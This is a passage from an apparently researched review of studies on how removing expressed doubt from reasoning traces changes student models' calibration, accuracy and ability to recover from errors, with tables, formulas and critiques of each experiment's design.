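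Shorter reasoning can't explain every drop either, since Thinkless lost 17 points even though its responses on this benchmark became 42% longer. The changes probably depend more on what each kind of training rewards than on the number of tokens.

For the preference training, which is their own alignment-aware method, the researchers took pairs of responses from two public collections of preference data and kept those in which the better response was also the shorter one. They then trained the model to favor the better response, using direct preference optimization (DPO). Qwen3-8B's reasoning became 19.3% shorter on reasoning benchmarks, with accuracy almost unchanged at 94.8% on GSM8K and 63.4% on MATH-500. On the harder AIME problems, however, its traces became slightly longer and accuracy fell by 3.3 points. With this method, a model can apparently reason more briefly without answering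 more unanswerable questions, but the reason is less clear because the researchers didn't test the preference data and the training method separately.

These results are only loosely connected to calibration. Zeng, Chen and colleagues didn't ask for confidence levels or measure how much doubt each method removed. Since none of the test questions had an answer, a model that declined every question would score 100%. The benchmark therefore measures how often a model declines to answer, but not whether it declines only when it should.

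### Students trained on traces full of doubt

If learning from expressed doubt makes models better calibrated, students trained on long, unedited traces should be less confident when they are more likely to be wrong. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues found that they were on reasoning problems, but not on factual questions. They compared Qwen2.5-32B, a chat model, with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a distilled student built on the same base model.

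| Chat model → distilled student | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 9.7% → 65.7% | 0.752 → 0.240 | 0.695 → 0.813 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 39.4% → 62.6% | 0.411 → 0.217 | 0.603 → 0.798 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 5.3% → 7.3% | 0.623 → 0.702 | 0.615 → 0.611 |
| FreshQA (facts) | 35.2% → 36.3% | 0.438 → 0.483 | 0.732 → 0.769 |

Much of the improvement in ECE on reasoning problems could come from higher accuracy alone. The difference between a model's average confidence and its accuracy can never be larger than its ECE:

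$$\bigl|\overline{\text{conf}} - \overline{\text{acc}}\bigr| = \Bigl|\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)\Bigr| \le \text{ECE}$$

Average confidence on AIME was therefore at most 85% for the chat model and at most 90% for the student. The student may have been as confident as the chat model but right far more often. The student's higher AUROC is better evidence that its confidence had become more informative.

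On the two factual sets, the chat model declined to answer 2,492 questions and the student declined only 76. On the questions that only the student attempted, it got 3.7% right and had an ECE of 0.717, which implies an average confidence of about 75%. A model can evidently learn to write "wait" and "maybe" and still not learn to say that it doesn't know.

One reason may be that DeepSeek kept only traces with correct answers, so every hedge in them came before a correct final answer. A student model trained on such data could learn to hesitate and then commit, but would see few examples of reasoning that ends without an answer. Another reason may be that the chat model learned to decline to answer when Qwen's developers trained it further after the base stage. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the traces or of the doubt in them.

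Yoon and colleagues tested the same two models on factual questions from TriviaQA and found the opposite result, with an ECE of 0.042 for the student and 0.129 for the chat model. The results differ partly because TriviaQA was easier for both models, which got more than 70% of it right but less than 8% of SimpleQA. Another reason is that Zeng, Xuan and colleagues calculated ECE only for attempted questions, which favors a model that skips the ones it can't answer. Among questions that both models attempted, the gap was smaller, with an ECE of 0.640 for the student and 0.591 for the chat model.

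How the researchers asked for confidence probably matters too. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues asked for a percentage, while Yoon and colleagues offered ten labeled levels. When Yoon's group asked for a plain number instead, the student lost nearly all of its calibration advantage. Its ECE was 0.184 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.195 for the chat model, and slightly worse than the chat model's on NonambigQA. Its AUROC was still higher on both sets. Training on long traces thus seems to improve a model's ranking of its answers by confidence more reliably than it improves the confidence numbers themselves.

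Some evidence also suggests that students can learn to use markers of uncertainty informatively. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained on synthetic traces in which symbols mark individual claims as certain or uncertain. In models above about 300 million parameters, traces with mostly uncertain markers led to less accurate statements, with factual precision falling from 0.50 to 0.41 in one case. In a model with 56 million parameters, the markers carried no information about accuracy. The comparison doesn't include models trained without the symbols, so it can't show whether removing them would worsen calibration.

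### When more reasoning makes models overconfident

The main argument that cutting traces might improve calibration is that longer reasoning can make a model overconfident. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to judge how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Reasoning models were right 48.7% of the time, while models that could search for evidence were right 89.3% of the time. Larger reasoning budgets consistently made the reasoning models more overconfident. If a model lacks the relevant facts, further reasoning may only produce more arguments for its first guess.

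*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) offers a theory of how reasoning can make a model overconfident. The model settles on a hypothesis early, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that hypothesis. The text becomes more consistent, so confidence rises, but the answer is no more likely to be right. This result follows easily from the assumption that the model never revises its hypothesis. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real reasoning models sometimes revise theirs, so the theory may better describe a student trained on traces without any corrections.

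Their experiment doesn't support the theory. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions with four instructions, ranging from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. From the first instruction to the last, accuracy rose from 46.1% to 73.9% and the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 49 points to 25. Expected calibration error (ECE) was highest with brief reasoning, at 0.104, and lowest with the most thorough reasoning, at 0.015. These ECE values can't be right if they come from the same answers as the gaps, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Only 42% of the responses were usable, and the model may have been more likely to give unusable ones when it was unsure.

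Stronger evidence suggests that the effect of extra reasoning on calibration depends on how much it improves accuracy. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models from early 2025, at three levels of reasoning effort. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose much more.

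Mei and colleagues also looked at questions the models got wrong at every level of effort. Since accuracy on these questions is zero, ECE is the model's average confidence in its wrong answers. More effort raised this confidence by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Reasoning that fails to correct a mistake can therefore make the model more confident in it.

The direction of the effect also depends on how confidence is measured. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which tests models that process both images and text, reports that reasoning usually made token probabilities less well calibrated. For one model on a visual mathematics benchmark, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.047 to 0.200. But reasoning improved calibration in all 16 comparisons when confidence was measured by how often repeated answers agreed. A model may become too sure of its answer within a single trace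 while its mistakes still vary between attempts.

None of these studies varied the amount of doubt separately from the amount of reasoning. A long trace may contain real alternatives, or it may keep adding support for the same answer. Cutting the added support could reduce overconfidence, but the experiment by Yoon and colleagues suggests that cutting the alternatives increases it. A developer who shortens traces without distinguishing between the two could get either result.

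Mei and colleagues also tested whether a model could correct its confidence by reviewing its trace, a method they call introspective uncertainty quantification. In a new session, the model received the question, its earlier trace and its answer, and rated how likely the answer was to be right. A neutral request slightly raised average ECE, while a request to look for flaws in the trace lowered it. With the second request, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with a confidence of 90–95% nearly doubled.

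Deleting doubt from the trace could make this kind of review less effective, though Mei and colleagues didn't test edited traces. In one example, a model was asked what year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a work from Richard Serra. It answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. The trace called 1961 likely based on the artists' biographies, and the review criticized these "inexact biographical guesses" and lowered the confidence to 20%. If an editor had turned the guesses into plain statements, the reviewing model would have had less reason to question them.

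## What happens to accuracy and error recovery

Models fine-tuned on reasoning traces that express no doubt usually get worse at hard mathematics, and some lose more than half of their accuracy. This evidence is more direct than the evidence on calibration, because several groups have trained models on such traces and measured their accuracy. The lack of doubt may not be the cause, however, because in most of these experiments the traces were also shorter, skipped steps or came from a model that had seen the solution, and any of these could hurt accuracy.

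### Fine-tuning on traces without doubt

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* reports the simplest experiment. The researchers told five models to solve problems without expressing doubt, then fine-tuned each model on 800 of its own correct solutions and tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

| Model | Before | After | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
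| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7% | 3.3% | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.0% | 30.0% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 80.0% | 43.3% | 11 |

All five models got worse, even though every training trace ended in the right answer. After training, the reasoning models also made fewer proactive corrections, about as few as standard models. This is the most direct sign so far that training a student model on traces without doubt can make it less likely to recover from errors.

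The largest drop may be partly an artifact of the scoring. The researchers credited each untrained model with the better of its scores at temperatures 0 and 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly the software draws tokens, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 80.0% at 0.7 but only 50.0% at 0. The paper doesn't state which temperature they used for the models trained without doubt. If it was 0, the drop at the same temperature is from 50.0% to 43.3%, or two problems instead of eleven. The three standard models would still have lost two or three problems each.

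The result for Qwen2.5-7B is odd for a different reason. Its score halved, even though its traces contained very little doubt to remove. In 4,800 sampled solutions, it made only 11 successful self-corrections, none of them proactive. The score fell from four right answers to two, which could easily be chance. But the training could also have done some other kind of damage, for instance if the instruction suppressed ordinary checks. The experiment can't rule this out because it has no control group of models fine-tuned on 800 of their own traces written in the usual way.

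The researchers also tried the reverse and fine-tuned models on LIMO-v2, the public set of 800 traces full of "wait". Qwen2.5-7B and the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B improved, with scores up to 2.6 times as high as before. Other models of similar size and initial accuracy got substantially worse on the same data. The researchers' explanation is that the models that improved already gave "Wait" and "Alternatively" a low but realistic probability where they appeared in the data, while the models that got worse gave them a far lower one before fine-tuning.

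This explanation came after the results, and the unfamiliar words may only reflect text that was unfamiliar throughout. LIMO's traces come from strong reasoning models, so they also differ from a weaker student's own work in length, method and amount of checking. The researchers argue that 800 examples are too few to teach much mathematics. That makes a change of habits the likelier reason for the gains, but expressing doubt is only one of the habits the traces could have taught.

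### A comparison with ordinary traces

Kim and colleagues included the missing control group. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on two sets of 800 correct responses. The model had written one set from the questions alone and the other with the full solution in view, which removes most of the doubt from the responses.

| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
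| Before fine-tuning | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Trained on ordinary traces | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Trained on solution-guided traces | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Fine-tuning on ordinary traces changed the model's accuracy little, but after fine-tuning on solution-guided traces, accuracy fell by about two thirds on both AIME sets and by more than a quarter on MATH-500, where it had been nearly perfect. These drops are too large and consistent to be chance, and keeping only traces with correct answers doesn't prevent them in a student model.

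The guided traces were also only about a sixth as long as the others, and a student that learns to write so much less has less room to compute, whether or not it expresses doubt. Kim and colleagues didn't train on doubtful traces as short as the guided ones, or on assertive traces as long as the others.

The guided traces may also omit steps that a student needs. One printed problem is to count the ways to place eight rooks on squares of the same color on a 9 × 9 board so that none attacks another. The solution depends on noticing that the white squares split into two independent groups, one in odd rows and columns and the other in even rows and columns. The extracts from the ordinary trace include two other methods before this structure appears, while those from the guided trace state it as a fact and go on to the arithmetic. Both traces reach the correct answer of 40,320, and both open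 in nearly the same tone, with "Alright" and "Hmm". The main difference is that the guided trace leaves out the search, so a student can't learn from it how to find the structure.

The remaining difference is how familiar each set was to the student. The student had written the ordinary traces itself, under the same conditions as the test. Most of their tokens already had a high probability, so training on them could change the model only slightly. The guided traces contain steps that are easy to predict from the solution but improbable from the question alone, and these steps produce large updates. The control shows that fine-tuning on 800 examples is harmless when the text is familiar, but familiar text that expresses no doubt might have been harmless too. The experiment with the no-doubt instruction avoids part of this problem, because those models never saw a solution, and it found smaller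 losses for the model used in both studies.

### Penalizing the words themselves

To isolate the effect of expressing doubt, Kim and colleagues penalized doubt markers during reinforcement learning. They used GRPO, the method with which DeepSeek trained R1. For each token that was one of ten doubt markers, they replaced the usual weight $A_t$ with

$$\tilde{A}_t = \min(A_t,\,-0.5)$$

In the earlier example, where right attempts had a weight of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58, "wait" would get −0.5 in a right attempt while the words around it keep +1.73. Nothing changes in the wrong attempts, because −0.58 is already below the limit. The model therefore learns to avoid the markers even where they led to the right answer.

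The penalized model wrote shorter responses and scored lower than the same model trained without the penalty. It trained on its own attempts and never saw a solution, so neither steps that an informed teacher skipped nor unfamiliar text can explain the drop.

Length is still a possible cause, because the responses became shorter here too. The penalty also applies to ordinary uses of words such as "check", "likely" and "might", and the experiment had no control that applied an equal penalty to other common words. Yu and colleagues used a similar control when they blocked words during generation. The experiment is good evidence that training a model not to use these words can hurt it, but this might be because the model stops checking or because it stops too early.

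The penalty did less damage than self-distillation with a full solution. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model still had other ways to express doubt. Another possibility is that self-distillation also does harm by skipping steps, which the penalty does not do.

### Self-distillation and the moving teacher

Kim and colleagues also compared GRPO with SDPO on about 14,000 mathematics problems. SDPO is a form of on-policy self-distillation in which the teacher sees a correct solution. GRPO raised the distilled DeepSeek model's score on AIME 2024 from 54.7% to 56.0%. SDPO with the full solution lowered the AIME score by about 40% and the score on the easier AMC 2023 by about 15%. Giving the teacher only the short write-up made the losses smaller, but the student still scored lower than before training.

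Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 45.9% for Qwen3-1.7B and 12.1% for Qwen3-8B, which may mean that smaller models depend more on written doubt. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, from another model family, also got worse. The change in tone extends beyond the ten counted words. When GPT-5.4 was asked to count every expression of uncertainty, it found an average of 21.4 per response before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO.

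One pair of printed responses shows how an error can remain uncorrected in confident reasoning. The problem is to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two numbers read across add up to 999 and the three numbers read down add up to 99. The digits in each column must therefore add up to 9, and those in the top row to 8. There are 45 ways to fill the top row, and each determines the bottom row.

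The model trained with SDPO derived both conditions. It then multiplied the ten possibilities for each column to get 1,000, without applying the condition on the top row. It checked its work by testing the example grid given in the problem, and concluded that all 1,000 arrangements were valid. But that grid satisfies both conditions, so it would pass whether the total was 45 or 1,000. The model trained with GRPO applied the condition on the top row and got 45. It then tried several grids of its own and twice expressed doubt about whether it had missed a constraint. These doubts only led it to confirm a correct result. The two answers differed because of the derivation, so the example illustrates an unnoticed error better than it illustrates a model correcting itself after writing "wait".

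Prompting the informed teacher to express as much uncertainty as possible made the student's responses longer and its scores slightly higher, but most of the loss on AIME 2024 remained. That prompt restores only part of the missing doubt, so this result doesn't show that natural doubt would be useless.

The harm also depends on whether the teacher changes during training. In standard SDPO, the teacher slowly follows the student. With $\phi$ for the teacher's weights and $\theta$ for the student's, each update is

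$$\phi \leftarrow 0.95\,\phi + 0.05\,\theta$$

If the teacher's weights move this far toward the student's at every training step, the original weights make up less than 1% of the teacher after 100 steps. Kim and colleagues found that responses shortened faster and accuracy fell further with a moving teacher than with a fixed one. They describe a feedback loop in which the student learns to sound more certain, the teacher absorbs part of that change, and the teacher's next targets sound even more certain. Lowering the learning rate tenfold delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

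Developers who edit traces offline could create a similar loop over several generations of models. If each student becomes the next teacher and an editor removes some of the remaining doubt each time, doubt would shrink even if each edit were mild. None of these studies tested this. Keeping only traces with correct answers at each round might slow the loss of accuracy.

### Narrow and broad tasks

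Self-distillation doesn't always reduce accuracy. In the original SDPO experiments on chemistry questions, tool use and programming, SDPO was more accurate than GRPO, with much shorter responses and fewer doubt markers. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to task coverage, meaning how varied the training problems are and how closely the test resembles them. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, with a tenth held out for testing. The programming set has 131 problems, used for both training and testing. The mathematics set has about 14,000 distinct problems, and the tests come from different competitions.

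A student model that repeatedly sees the same six types of question can learn a reliable procedure for each, so it has little need to check its choice of method. On an unfamiliar problem, choosing the method is often the hard part, so doubt should be more useful there.

To test this within mathematics, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode switched off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, further shortening began to hurt performance, and SDPO's training score fell behind GRPO's. As the number of problems grew, GRPO produced longer responses that expressed more doubt, and its scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 rose.

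Training with SDPO on the fewest problems gave the best results on those problems and the worst on these unseen tests. The models trained this way also showed the largest drop in doubt markers. Kim and colleagues take this as support for their account. But a model trained repeatedly on a handful of problems would probably do badly on new ones anyway, and the loss of doubt could be another effect of the same overfitting.

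In one exception, the same version of Qwen3-8B, trained with SDPO on the full mathematics set, improved from 67% to 73% on the unseen AMC 2023 problems with responses about half as long. On the harder AIME 2024, it fell from 25% to 23%. Evidently, suppressing doubt can still allow accuracy to improve on new problems if they are easy enough, although GRPO improved the model much more on both tests.

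Developers who rely on the usual tests could miss the damage. If the held-out questions are of the same types as the training questions, a student model that no longer expresses doubt may appear both more accurate and cheaper to run.

### Learning to correct planted errors

Accuracy measures error recovery only indirectly, because a model can score well by making few errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested recovery directly by planting errors in the text. In the simplest task, the question is what 1 + 1 is, and the planted answer is 3. This wrong answer appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then has to continue. Two further sets use multi-step mathematics, one with errors written by GPT-4.1 and the other with errors that models had actually made.

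If a model corrects the user's error but not the same error in its own reply, it can't be for lack of knowledge. Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after the error in its own reply}}{\text{accuracy after the same error from the user}}$$

Across 14 models without special reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. This is the relative drop in correct answers when an error is in the model's own reply rather than the user's message, not the share of errors the models missed. On the set with errors by GPT-4.1, for instance, the models reached the right answer in 88.1% of cases when the error came from the user and in 18.3% when it was in their own reply. They failed to recover from 81.7% of the errors in their own replies, and the blind spot calculated from these averages is 79%.

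Planted errors also make models look more capable of recovery than they are. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected in their own answers, and presented them as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, and may have been unable to identify the rest.

The blind spot probably comes from the training data. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "However" in public datasets. A typical example from ordinary instruction data had none, while two sets of reasoning traces had medians of 30 and 170. People who write example answers for training rarely include a mistake and its correction, and human raters tend to prefer answers without either.

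Tsui then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 short reasoning traces that include such corrections. The average blind spot fell by 76.0%.

| Before → after fine-tuning | Error from the user | Error in its own reply | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 79.7% → 67.8% | 13.6% → 61.9% | 0.829 → 0.088 |
| School problems, errors by GPT-4.1 | 65.2% → 55.6% | 1.9% → 36.3% | 0.971 → 0.347 |
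| Competition problems, real model errors | 18.1% → 29.5% | 2.0% → 23.2% | 0.889 → 0.212 |

Most of the reduction on the first two sets reflects better self-correction, but part of it comes from the model getting worse at correcting the user, which also lowers the blind spot. On the school problems, the model recovered from its own planted errors 36.3% of the time, up from 1.9%. More than 98% of the training traces weren't about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of returning to its earlier statements.

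In a control experiment, Tsui fine-tuned on the same data with the correction content removed, and attributes "a large share" of the reduction to the removed content. The remaining text still included passages that rule out wrong options in multiple-choice questions, which resemble trying an answer and rejecting it. This is the closest of these experiments to what an editor does when cutting corrections from a trace, and it suggests that the cut passages teach recovery. But the model hardly ever corrected itself before fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a model that already has the habit would lose it.

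The ability to correct errors was present before fine-tuning. Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the 14 models' blind spot by 89.3% without any training. On the school problems, accuracy rose from 18.3% to 79.6% with "Wait", 61.1% with "But" and 60.2% with "However". "But" and "However" mark a contrast without expressing uncertainty, so a good part of the benefit comes from a cue to contradict the preceding text. Since every test case contained an error, the experiment couldn't measure how often the same cue would make a model abandon a correct answer.

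### Whether tone alone matters to a student

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing whether an editor can remove the hesitant tone from a trace while keeping every check and correction. Its method is meant to let companies show users a model's reasoning while making it less useful as training data for competitors. The first step has GPT-4o turn self-talk into declarative sentences and leave everything else unchanged. Words associated with self-talk fell from 2.9% of the text to 0.4%. By the paper's similarity measure, 91% of the original text still had a close match in the rewritten version, so these traces lost far less content than the solution-guided ones.

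Students trained on the rewritten traces did worse than those trained on the originals in every comparison. For five students with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, average accuracy on four benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science fell by 6 to 11 points. On AIME 2024, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 46.9% with the rewritten traces and 54.2% with the originals.

However, the rewriting also moves intermediate conclusions ahead of the reasoning behind them. In the counting example, the text would state that the total is 47 and only then count the multiples of 3, 5 and 15. This order doesn't hurt a reader, but a student model trained on such text learns to write down a result before doing the work. This could account for much or perhaps all of the damage. Ding and colleagues argue that words such as "Hmm" influence training because student models give them low probabilities, which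 produces large updates, but they don't report results for changing the tone alone.

In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) added the style of a reasoning model to traces that lacked it. They prompted GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, to backtrack as much as possible and to mark each turn with phrases such as "Wait", "Let me double-check" and "What if". They kept about 18,000 traces with correct answers and trained three student models on them. For comparison, they trained the same students on an equal number of R1's traces, on the answers alone, and on versions of the GPT-4o traces altered to end in wrong answers.

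| MATH-500 / AIME 2024 (%) | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 36.4 / 6.7 | 52.8 / 10.0 | 76.8 / 16.7 |
| Answers only | 40.6 / 6.7 | 56.2 / 13.3 | 78.8 / 20.0 |
| Scripted traces, wrong answers | 48.2 / 10.0 | 62.8 / 20.0 | 80.2 / 26.7 |
| Scripted traces, right answers | 64.2 / 16.7 | 77.0 / 33.3 | 83.4 / 46.7 |
| R1's own traces | 68.4 / 23.3 | 78.2 / 33.3 | 89.0 / 53.3 |

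The scripted traces worked nearly as well as R1's. Even those with wrong answers helped more than training on the answers alone, although most of their reasoning was still correct up to the end. The teacher, GPT-4o, solved 16.7% of the AIME problems when following the same script, while the largest student trained on its traces solved 46.7%. The student can hardly have gained this much from the teacher's mathematics. It probably learned to work at greater length and go back over its own steps, which helped it use knowledge it already had.

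These results don't show that the doubtful wording itself caused the improvement. The student models all wrote much longer responses after training, and no comparison group trained on equally long traces without the scripted phrases. Lippmann and Yang explicitly don't claim that style alone improves reasoning.

The experiment suggests that a student model can become more accurate by imitating expressions of doubt as a routine, even when the doubt is not sincere. GPT-4o wrote "Wait" because the prompt asked for it, and may have been sure of its answer throughout. But there is no reason to expect a student that learns this routine to write "Wait" more often when it is likely to be wrong, so a gain in accuracy from such traces is weak evidence of better calibration.

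### From missed errors to false confidence

A model that doesn't detect an error has no reason to lower its confidence. Poorer error recovery can therefore make a model more overconfident even if the way it states confidence stays the same.

Suppose a model makes a mistake on 50 of 100 problems. It notices 20 of these mistakes, fixes 12 and gets stuck on the other 8. It states 40% confidence when it is stuck and 90% otherwise. Its accuracy is 62% and its average confidence is 86%, so it is overconfident by 24 points. After training on traces without doubt, it makes the same 50 mistakes but notices none of them. Accuracy falls to 50%, confidence rises to 90%, and the gap grows to 40 points. Of the 16 additional points, 12 come from the mistakes it no longer fixes and 4 from higher confidence. The AUROC falls from 0.61 to 0.50 because the model no longer states lower confidence on the eight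 problems where it was stuck, and those were the only wrong answers a user could distinguish by their confidence.

The example assumes that the model still states 90% confidence on problems it now gets wrong, but none of the fine-tuning experiments above measured stated confidence. Self-distillation can also narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy where it improves accuracy, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. But their Olmo model became more overconfident on chemistry after training on tool use. This fits the task coverage results, in which student models lost the most accuracy on problems unlike their training data.

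## When cutting doubt improves the trained model

Cutting some of the doubt from training traces can also make student models more accurate, even on hard competition mathematics. The gains come mostly from removing traces in which the teacher keeps jumping to new ideas, or from removing passages the teacher wrote after justifying its answer. Most of these cuts are more selective than those that caused the large losses above, and they leave a good deal of doubt in the data.

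### Traces that branch too often

*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* compares two teachers: DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version of R1, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers gave both the same set of about 500,000 difficult mathematics problems, kept only the traces with correct answers, and fine-tuned four base models on each teacher's traces.

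The students trained on gpt-oss's traces did better in all four cases. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 54.6% against 49.5%; for Qwen3-8B, it was 62.7% against 57.4%; and for Llama3.1-8B, it was 50.5% against 29.5%. Neither training the students for longer nor letting them write longer answers closed the gap.

The main difference the researchers found between the teachers was how often they changed direction. According to a model that labeled each step, R1 proposed a new idea in 33.3% of its steps, compared with 22.5% for gpt-oss. R1 followed one proposal immediately with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. Students trained on R1's traces learned to do the same and sometimes returned to approaches that had already failed.

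Traces from gpt-oss, the better teacher, explore fewer alternatives than R1's but still contain hedges and corrections. "Check", "Actually", "Wait" and "might" are among their typical high-loss words. Verification and backtracking make up 2.9% of gpt-oss's steps, compared with 4.7% of R1's.

The researchers also deleted a random 10% of the steps from every trace and trained again. Accuracy dropped clearly with gpt-oss's traces but hardly at all with R1's, and on a few benchmarks it rose. R1's traces therefore seem to contain many steps that a student model doesn't need. Because the deletions were random, the test can't show whether those are the steps that express doubt.

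A more targeted test selected traces by their wording. For each R1 trace, the researchers calculated the share of steps containing words such as "Perhaps", "Another" and "Alternatively". They trained some students on the traces with the lowest shares and, as a control, others on the traces with the highest shares.

| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, longer answers allowed |
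|---|---|---|---|
| All R1 traces | 57.4 | 49.5 | 54.9 |
| Least branching 90% | 58.2 | 51.3 | 58.5 |
| Least branching 50% | 59.6 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Most branching 50% | 56.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| All but the longest 20% | 54.5 | 44.4 | 48.4 |

The largest average gain is 3.6 points, for Qwen2.5-7B trained without the 10% of traces that branch most. The largest gain on AIME 2025 is 5.1 points, for Qwen3-8B trained on the half that branch least. Shorter traces can't explain these gains, because dropping the longest traces lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points. The longest traces probably belong to the hardest problems, which may be the most useful for training the student model.

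Branching explains only part of the difference between the teachers. With the best filter, Qwen3-8B gained 2.2 of the 5.3 points that separate R1's students from gpt-oss's. The filter keeps or drops whole traces. It selects against hedging, but the traces it keeps still have all their hedges and corrections, so the result isn't evidence for deleting hedges from inside a trace.

### Text after the conclusion

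He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, cut only the end of each trace. They started from 4,780 correct traces written by a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model. A 27-billion-parameter editor model marked which sentences after the conclusion a reader could skip and still reach the answer. The editor could only delete, so everything before the cut stayed word for word.

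Since the editor is expensive to run, they also trained a cheaper substitute, Harmful Continuation Cut (HCC). A small language model with fixed weights reads the question and the trace, and an added network gives each sentence $t$ a score $\pi_t$ for being the last one to keep. If the editor's last kept sentence is $c^*$, the main training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cut}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\pi_{c^*})}{\sum_{j}\exp(\pi_j)}$$

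which is low when the editor's choice has by far the highest score. The network also learns to estimate how unpredictable each sentence is and how far it moves the small model's internal state toward its final state. In the text the editor removed, sentences tended to be hard to predict but to move the state little. He and colleagues trained HCC on one teacher's traces and used it to cut the other's.

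| Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks (%) | Llama3.2-3B, Qwen traces | Llama3.2-3B, DeepSeek traces | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen traces | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete traces | 36.3 | 41.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 |
| Cut by the editor | 45.7 | 49.8 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| Cut by HCC | 45.2 | 49.3 | 80.4 | 82.6 |
| Branching heuristic | 40.2 | 41.7 | 78.7 | 80.9 |

The gains are large for the small Llama model, whose responses also became much shorter. Complete traces seem to have taught this model little, and part of the gain may come from avoiding the harm of training on them. After training on complete traces, it scored 29.8% or 38.4% on MATH-500, depending on the teacher, whereas Lippmann and Yang measured 36.4% for a Llama model of the same size without fine-tuning.

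The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are mixed. The editor's cuts raised the average by about two points, but most of that gain comes from two or three more right answers on AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. HCC lowered the average in one of the two cases. The heuristic from the branching study (last row of the table) helped Llama and slightly hurt Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Where the cut falls matters a great deal. When He and colleagues removed an equally long ending whether or not the reasoning had finished, the Llama model averaged 29.0%, well below its score when trained on complete traces.

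The example printed by He and colleagues is less clear than they suggest. John drives away from home for 3 hours at 60 mph and turns around. He sits in traffic for 2 hours, then drives half an hour at 30 mph and 1.5 hours at 80 mph. The model trained on cut traces subtracts the return distances from 180 miles and correctly puts him 45 miles from home, though it still writes "But wait" just before the first subtraction. The model trained on complete traces adds the distances and gets 315. It then checks its work, gets 175 by another route, and compares the two numbers until it runs out of tokens. The paper describes 315 as the correct answer that the model went on to doubt, but 315 is wrong, so the model had found a real conflict and failed to resolve it.

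### Fewer checks without retraining

Some researchers have reduced doubt while a model is running, without retraining it. In *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) used a second model to find traces in which R1-Distill-Qwen-32B repeatedly verified information that was already correct, which they call self-doubt. It appeared in 62% of the traces on MATH-500, but only 13.5% on GSM8K-Zero (a set of very easy questions) and 5.9% on GSM8K.

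As a remedy, they prompt the model to check whether any necessary information is missing, to report this if so, and otherwise to answer in as few tokens as possible. On MATH-500, self-doubt fell to 38.2%, the average response shrank from 3,058 tokens to 2,141, and accuracy rose from 92.4% to 93.6%.

The gains in accuracy don't seem to come mainly from less self-doubt. The largest gain was on GSM8K-Zero, from 72.9% to 89.6%, where self-doubt fell by only three points. On GSM8K, self-doubt nearly tripled and accuracy still rose by one point. The prompt changes several things at once, and the instruction to look for missing information may matter more than the reduction in doubt.

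Luo and Chen (2026), in *DoubtLess*, intervene at each token. While Qwen3-32B writes its trace, a much smaller model reads the same text twice, once with an instruction to be brief and once with an instruction to double-check everything. Each reading gives every possible next token a score. The method adds the difference to the large model's own scores:

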